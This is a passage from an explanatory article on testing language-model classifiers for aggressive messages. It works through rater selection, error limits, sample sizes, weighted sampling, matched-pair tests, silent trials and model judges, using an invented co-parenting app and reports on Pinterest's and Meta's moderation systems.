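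A model's strictness can also depend on which group a comment targets. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared language models' ratings of hateful comments and found significant shifts in strictness in 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group. Developers need error rates for each group because an overall rate doesn't show these differences.

The failures are worse with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use with pride or affection. For *Policy Over Purpose*, members of these communities judged 300 posts, assuming that the writer was also a member. Across the systems tested, which included GPT-4o, agreement with the raters' majority (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system agreed with the raters less than chance would predict. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use. Adding a sentence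 that permitted reclaimed language made ShieldGemma more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory uses.

### Whose judgement should count?

The sender, the recipient and a stranger may each have a good reason to claim the final say.

| Whose judgement | Strongest reason for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Only the sender knows what the message was meant to do | A sender can deny an attack or fail to notice one |
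| Recipient | The recipient suffers the harm and knows the relationship | A controlling partner can call any refusal an attack |
| Outside observer | An observer has no stake in the argument and can hold both sides to one standard | An observer doesn't know the shared history |
| Expert | An expert can apply a written definition consistently | The definition may differ from what ordinary people mean by aggression |
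| Community | Members know what words mean among themselves | A community can get used to insulting some of its members |

Some evidence supports relying on experts. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) had two students label 400 tweets as toxic or not without any criteria, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52. Two linguistics students trained to use detailed criteria reached 0.75. The change of raters may explain part of the gain. The criteria also changed what was being measured, since labels made with and without them agreed only weakly (kappa 0.29–0.40). Nor does higher agreement show that the criteria are right. They count an imperative such as "Shut the door" as intensifying aggression, which would be a poor rule for a household, where such requests are ordinary.

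The case for relying on a community's own judgement is strongest when outsiders misunderstand its ordinary speech, as with reclaimed slurs or the religious advice in the Arabic comments. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online-safety company, propose comparing a classifier with an individual native speaker on the same messages. Five open systems did worse than the native speaker in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

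As with sarcasm, the best way to decide whether a message is aggressive depends on how the label will be used. The recipient's reaction matters most for a private warning, and the sender's intention matters most for a report to an employer. Even so, a warning must not treat a refusal as aggressive just because a partner resents it, and trained reviewers should apply a published definition before an employer disciplines anyone. On a forum, members who share the writers' dialect and culture are the best judges of everyday speech, but the panel that labels messages should also include people from the group that a message targets.

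## How to test a classifier before real people use it

Once developers have chosen a panel of raters, they can measure how often a classifier disagrees with the panel. Published scores are a poor substitute for this test because they are based on different messages and definitions of aggression, and often on older models.

Suppose a small company is building a chat app that separated parents use to arrange school runs, holidays and money. The app checks each message before delivery and privately warns the sender if the message seems aggressive. As in SpeakSoftly, the sender can rewrite the message or send it anyway. The company and its figures are invented, but it can base most of its test plan on work by the image-sharing site Pinterest and on recent statistical work on models that check other models.

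### Deciding which errors are tolerable

The company should set its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that its classifier already meets. Suppose it wants to catch at least 80% of aggressive messages and have at most half of its flags be wrong. If 5% of messages are aggressive, a classifier that catches 80% of them correctly flags 4% of all messages. Its wrong flags can then make up at most another 4% of all messages, so it can flag at most 4.2% of the acceptable ones (0.04 / 0.95).

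These limits are suitable only for private warnings. Separated parents sometimes end up in court, where a log showing that one of them ignored forty warnings could seriously hurt that parent's case, even if twenty of the warnings were wrong. The company should either not keep such a log or set much stricter limits.

Pinterest also fixes its limits in advance. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates what share of each day's views goes to posts that break a given policy. A language model labels a daily sample of posts. Before Pinterest relies on the model for a new policy, it takes four steps:

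1. Policy experts label a set of posts, known as the gold set, to supply the right answers.
2. The experts review the prompt, and the developers tune it to reduce false positives while keeping recall above a minimum.
3. Three people label each post in a comparison sample and the majority decides. Pinterest compares the model's estimate of how common violations are with theirs.
4. The measurement goes live only if the model's errors and its difference from the human estimate are within the limits for that policy.

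Pinterest does not disclose the limits, but Dobi and colleagues report how several labellers compared with a single trained reviewer on two policies. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False-positive rate, policy A | Recall, policy B | False-positive rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
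| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model answers | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms than the reviewer on policy A and more on policy B. The prompts may explain part of this difference, since Pinterest had tuned the policy A prompt to reduce false positives. A good result under one definition and prompt doesn't carry over to another, so the company has to test the exact combination of definition and prompt it plans to use.

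In the first row, three reviewers voting together did better than one on both measures. A model described as being as good as a person can therefore match a single reviewer and still do worse than a panel.

Pinterest uses the labels only to estimate totals, not to act against individual posts, so a miss and a false alarm can cancel out. Each error still affects the parents even if the total is right, because a false alarm gives one parent an unfair warning and a miss lets an insult reach another.

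### How many messages to label

The company should build its gold set by picking messages at random from everything that separated parents sent each other. If it asked for examples of arguments instead, it would get too many hostile messages and overestimate the classifier's precision. Both parents in each pair must give permission, and those with the worst conflicts may refuse, so the sample will probably be somewhat calmer than is typical.

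The number of messages depends on how precise the answer must be. Suppose the company expects a recall of about 85% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points. For a 95% confidence interval, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196

All 196 messages must be aggressive, because recall is measured only on aggressive messages. If 5% of messages are aggressive, people would need to label about 3,900 random ones to find that many (196 / 0.05). At 1%, they would need to label 19,600. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would take four times as many messages.

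The false-positive rate is much easier to measure because about 3,700 of the same 3,900 messages would be acceptable. That is enough to estimate a rate of 4% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

### Finding more aggressive messages

Labelling 3,900 messages to find 196 is wasteful, so the company can label more of the messages that are likely to be aggressive. Pinterest does this with posts. An existing safety model gives each post a risk score, and the post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by that score. A small constant added to the score gives every post some chance of selection. When Pinterest calculates the result, it corrects for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to posts that were less likely to be chosen. On three policies, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when sampling by views alone.

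For the parents' app, two groups are enough. Suppose a rough classifier sorts 20,000 messages into 2,000 that look risky and 18,000 that don't.

| | Look risky | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Messages collected | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Messages that people label | 500 | 900 |
| Messages that each labelled one represents | 4 | 20 |
| Aggressive messages found | 200 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged by the app's classifier | 180 | 4 |

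The estimated number of aggressive messages is 200 × 4 + 10 × 20 = 1,000, or 5% of the total. The classifier catches an estimated 180 × 4 + 4 × 20 = 800 of them, so its recall is 80%. Without the weights, the recall estimate would be 184 / 210 = 88%, which is too high because the sample contains a disproportionate share of obvious insults, which the classifier catches more often.

People labelled 1,400 messages and found 210 aggressive ones, compared with about 70 expected in a random sample of that size. But the margin of error for recall falls only from about 9 points to about 8, because ten messages represent a fifth of all the aggression. Dobi and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Moderate use of the risk scores made the 95% interval 46% narrower. Extreme use made the interval almost three times as wide as moderate use did, even though violations made up a fifth of the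 sample.

The rough classifier should be a different model from the one under test. If the company sorted messages with the app's own classifier, every insult it missed would be in the group that people check least.

### Functional tests and matched pairs

Even a large random sample contains few examples of each difficult kind of message. A sample with 196 aggressive messages might include only eight polite insults, too few to show whether the classifier can recognise them.

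Functional tests check a classifier on one kind of difficulty at a time. The term comes from software engineering, where developers test each function of a program separately. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech with HateCheck, which sorts its sentences into 29 such tests. A low score on one test identifies a specific weakness that a single overall score would hide.

Dragomir has since used HateCheck to compare definitions, and Wang and Song have used it to compare targeted groups. Wang and Song's models made so few errors that the test no longer separates good models from excellent ones. Its sentences have also been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. A test for the parents' app can copy HateCheck's design, but it needs new sentences about individuals.

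Matched pairs make the tests more precise. The two messages in each pair are as similar as possible, except that only one attacks the other parent.

| Difficulty | Acceptable | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | "You're wrong about Sunday, and I won't swap." | "You're a waste of space, and I won't swap." |
| Blunt request | "Bring her inhaler when you come. Don't forget it again." | "Bring her inhaler when you come. Even an idiot could remember it." |
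| Teasing | "You muppet, you packed two left shoes! Leo thinks it's the best joke ever." | "You muppet, you packed two left shoes. No wonder Leo is ashamed of his dad." |
| Sarcasm | "Great timing by the trains again. Can you start dinner?" | "Great timing by Father of the Year again. Can you start dinner?" |
| Polite hostility | "Thank you for trying with her homework. I know your week was hectic." | "Thank you for trying with her homework. I know your schooling was limited." |

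The two messages in each row have the same number of second-person words, so the bias that Yue and Vance found can't explain a difference between the verdicts. The company should test for that bias separately, with pairs such as "You're wrong about Sunday" and "That's wrong about Sunday". The classifier should label both messages "acceptable".

The panel should label the pairs without seeing the intended answers. Some pairs will fail this check. If the parents are on bad terms, for example, the panel may consider "you muppet" hostile in both versions. If the app will give the classifier earlier messages, both the panel and the classifier should see them in the test.

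A pair should count as correct only if the classifier gets both messages right. A classifier that flags everything gets half of the messages right but none of the pairs. With 100 pairs of each kind, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. These scores show which kinds of message the classifier tends to get wrong, but they can't be used to calculate its precision in real use, because the test set is deliberately half aggressive.

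### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A language model may classify the same message differently on a second run. Suppose two classifiers each flag 4% of acceptable messages. One always flags the same messages, so the developers can study them and revise the prompt. The other flags different ones each time, so a parent who resends a message unchanged may find that the warning has disappeared. Because a single run can't show this difference, the company should run the classifier five times on the same messages and report how many verdicts changed, along with the average error rates.

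Testing should also include several prompts that mean the same thing, such as versions that reorder the exceptions or replace "aggressive" with "hostile". This rewording should affect the results less than the seven definitions in Dragomir's test did, since those differed in meaning. If it doesn't, the measured error rates depend on arbitrary choices of wording.

The developers should do all this on one set of messages and keep another set unused until they have settled on a prompt. Otherwise they will choose wording that happens to suit the test messages, and the final score will be too high, as it probably was in the study of teenagers' Instagram messages.

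### What an average hides

The company should report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of message and each group of senders, including people who write in a second language or in a dialect such as African American English. Measuring recall to within 5 points takes 196 aggressive messages from each group, which a small company may not be able to collect. False alarms are easier to check. About 370 acceptable messages from a group are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 4% to within 2 points.

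Testing matters at companies such as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which is replacing human moderators with language models. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the reviewing for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian in November that the change was "a mess". They said the AI systems misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that they shouldn't. They also said that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected and that some teams have only half their former staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans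 on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. In an invented example, human reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts in a test and the AI wrongly removes 87.

| Language of the post | Wrong removals by people | Wrong removals by AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 50 |
| Other languages | 20 | 37 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 85% more in other languages. An employee who handles complaints from people who use those languages would see the system getting worse. Meta's statement doesn't break down the results by language or type of content, so it doesn't address the employees' main complaint. It also omits the original error rate, so 13% fewer mistakes could mean a fall from 40% to 35% or from 1.0% to 0.87%.

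It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes the Financial Times report, already includes the same 13% and 10% figures. It adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. If the November figures come from the earlier tests, they may describe a model that Meta no longer uses.

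Results for single areas suggest that the improvement varies widely around the average. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company's systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes that area, the improvement elsewhere must be smaller, and some areas may have got worse. The post gives no result for bullying or harassment. According to the post, Meta compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and uses it only if it consistently beats the existing methods. This procedure is sensible, but the post doesn't give the accuracy a model must reach.

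The employees who spoke to the Guardian named a group of users for whom the average error rate may be wrong. Their complaints don't establish an error rate for that group, because the employees may have seen an unusual share of failures, and they had watched colleagues lose their jobs. Meta could settle the question by publishing its error rates by language.

Their concern has precedent. The digital-rights group EFF cites leaked Meta documents, according to which the company's older systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This figure needs a clearer denominator, since it could mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong or that the systems deleted 77% of the nonviolent Arabic posts.

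The same mistakes can also look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals was wrong and that fewer than one in 1,000 posts was wrongly removed. The second figure sounds better mainly because most posts are harmless and no system would remove them.

By the middle of 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates such figures by having people relabel a sample of removed posts. Two people may check a post, with a third to settle disagreements. This measures precision well, but it can't measure how many hostile posts the classifier missed, because the sample includes only posts that were removed.

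### A silent trial

The next step for the parents' app is to run the classifier on live messages without showing any warnings, which engineers call shadow mode. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how DoorDash, a delivery company, uses AI to screen chats between its drivers and customers. In *After It Works*, a talk about the company's moderation platform, Pereira lists shadow mode and tests on past data among the ways to change a prompt or model safely.

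A silent trial runs the classifier on parents' real messages without showing them any warnings. It shows how the classifier handles everyday messages, such as shopping lists and notes about late trains, before its warnings can annoy anyone. The parents should know about the trial and agree to it, because the software still reads their private messages.

The trial first gives the share of messages that the classifier flags. Suppose one candidate flags 20%, and earlier tests put its recall at 0.917 and its specificity at 0.85. Specificity is the share of acceptable messages that it passes, so its false-positive rate is 0.15. The true share of aggressive messages is then about 6.5%:

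(0.20 − 0.15) / (0.917 − 0.15) = 0.05 / 0.767 = 0.065

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, the usual way to adjust for known error rates, from a 1978 paper. Only about 6.0% of all messages are correct flags (0.917 × 0.065), so 70% of this candidate's warnings would be wrong, and the company should reject it.

The estimate of 6.5% depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 13%, the estimate would be 8.9%, and if it were 17%, the estimate would be 4.0%. People have to label about 1,200 acceptable messages to measure the false-positive rate to within 2 percentage points. Dobi and colleagues likewise spend most of their checking on acceptable posts. When only one in 1,000 posts is a violation, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's detections wrong. Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected figure in its internal reports and applies the correction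 once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

The error rates must also come from the same kind of messages. If the candidate had flagged only 14% of the parents' messages, the formula would give a negative share, which would show that the 15% false alarm rate doesn't apply to those messages.

### Letting a model check the warnings

A silent trial can produce thousands of warnings, more than a small panel can read. The company could ask a stronger model to judge whether each one is right, but this judge makes mistakes too. The method that Feng and colleagues propose in *Noisy but Valid* takes those mistakes into account. Applied to the warnings, it has five steps:

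1. People check a small random sample of the warnings.
2. The judge checks the same warnings, which shows how often it rejects wrong ones and how often it rejects right ones.
3. The company calculates what share of warnings the judge would reject if the classifier were exactly at the tolerable limit.
4. It lowers this share by a safety margin, to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's errors.
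5. The judge checks a large number of other warnings. The classifier passes if the judge rejects a smaller share than the lowered limit.

Suppose a second candidate produces 5,400 warnings. People check 400 of them and find 160 wrong. The judge rejects 144 of those 160 (90%) and 12 of the 240 right ones (5%). The company tolerates 50% wrong warnings, and at that limit the judge would reject

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.50 = 47.5%

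The safety margin is

1.645 × √(0.475 × 0.525 / 5,000 + 0.50² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 160 + 0.50² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 240) = 2.5 points

The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the large sample and uncertainty in the judge's two rejection rates. With the factor 1.645, a classifier exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The candidate therefore passes if the judge rejects fewer than 45% of the other 5,000 warnings. It would pass with 1,950 rejections, or 39%.

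Without the correction, the company might compare the judge's answers directly with its 50% limit. A classifier whose warnings are wrong 52% of the time would then usually pass, because the judge would mark only about 49% of its warnings as wrong.

The judge's 5,000 labels add little to the 400 human labels. With the human labels alone, a candidate would pass if people found fewer than about 46% of the warnings wrong, and adding the judge's labels raises the equivalent figure to about 47%. Another 5,000 labels from the judge would barely change this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of warnings that people checked. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be before it improves on human labels alone. They acknowledge that a rival method, prediction-powered inference, often makes better use of the same labels, but prefer theirs because it also shows how reliable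 the judge is.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a way to get more from a few human labels. It looks for the combination of error rates and failure rate that best fits the human and judge labels together, rather than calculating the judge's error rates first and then applying a correction. The human labels also set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. If the judge recognised 18 of 20 wrong warnings, the range for its recognition rate would be about 78–94%. With 180 of 200, it would be about 87–92%. A range that is too narrow can exclude the true rate and bias the result.

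Another version groups the messages by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group, since a judge is likely to make more mistakes when its confidence is low. This reduced the average squared error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative, and the reduction was largest when there were few human labels.

Neither method should replace separate tests for the two kinds of error. If the company set a single limit of 10% on all wrong verdicts, a classifier that never flagged anything would pass, because only 5% of messages are aggressive. The example above covers only false alarms, and misses are harder for a model to check. A classifier that meets the company's limits lets through about 91 acceptable messages for every aggressive one, so a model judge that wrongly objected to 5% of the acceptable ones would raise about five false objections for each real miss it found.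 People will have to look for misses themselves, using oversampling.

### After the warnings go live

The company can record how often senders skip the warnings, but a skip doesn't mean that a warning was wrong. An angry parent may skip a fair warning, while a tired parent may accept an unfair one because the suggested wording is good enough. Suppose people skip 70% of wrong warnings and 40% of right ones. If 600 of 1,000 warnings are wrong, they skip 580. If a better classifier halves the number of wrong warnings to 300 of 1,000, they still skip 490, a drop of only about 16%. Skips could also rise without any change in the classifier because people grow tired of the pop-ups.

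Complaints are also a poor measure of how often a classifier is wrong. Most people won't report an unfair warning that they could skip in a second, so the number of complaints understates the number of false alarms. Those who do complain are probably more likely than others to have been wronged, so the share of complaints that are justified overstates the share of all warnings that are unfair. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews platforms' moderation decisions, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026 and often overturned the decisions. That is good evidence that platforms make many mistakes, but it doesn't show what share of all their decisions is wrong.

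Misses leave even less evidence because, as in SpeakSoftly, neither person can tell that one has occurred. DoorDash judges its moderation by whether incidents decline rather than by model accuracy. That measure is closer to what people care about, but the number of reported incidents can also fall because users leave or stop reporting them.

The only direct check is to keep labelling messages, so the panel should regularly receive random samples of the warnings that people skipped, those they accepted, and the messages that passed without a warning. Pinterest similarly sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and periodically tests the model on a fresh gold set, because the posts, the policy or the model may have changed. Where possible, it also uses a fixed version of the model so that the supplier can't change the verdicts without notice.

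When Pinterest's estimate of violations suddenly rises, its staff first suspect labeling errors. They run the model again on the same posts and have experts examine the detections that affected the estimate most before accepting that violations have really increased.

Meta's reports show why this caution is necessary. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025, although the rate of mistakes was otherwise stable. The measured prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen a few months earlier, which Meta attributed largely to better training for the people who label the samples. Meta's *False Positive Volume* also points out that even if the classifier's precision stays the same, its mistakes affect more people whenever the company acts on more posts.

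The company that runs the parents' app can guard against such confusion by keeping a few hundred old messages with their original labels. Each month, the classifier and some of the raters label them again. If the classifier's labels have changed, the cause is the model or the prompt. If the raters' labels have changed, their standard has shifted. If both sets of labels are the same as before but the app is issuing more warnings, the parents are probably writing different messages, perhaps because they have to agree on who has the children for the school holidays.
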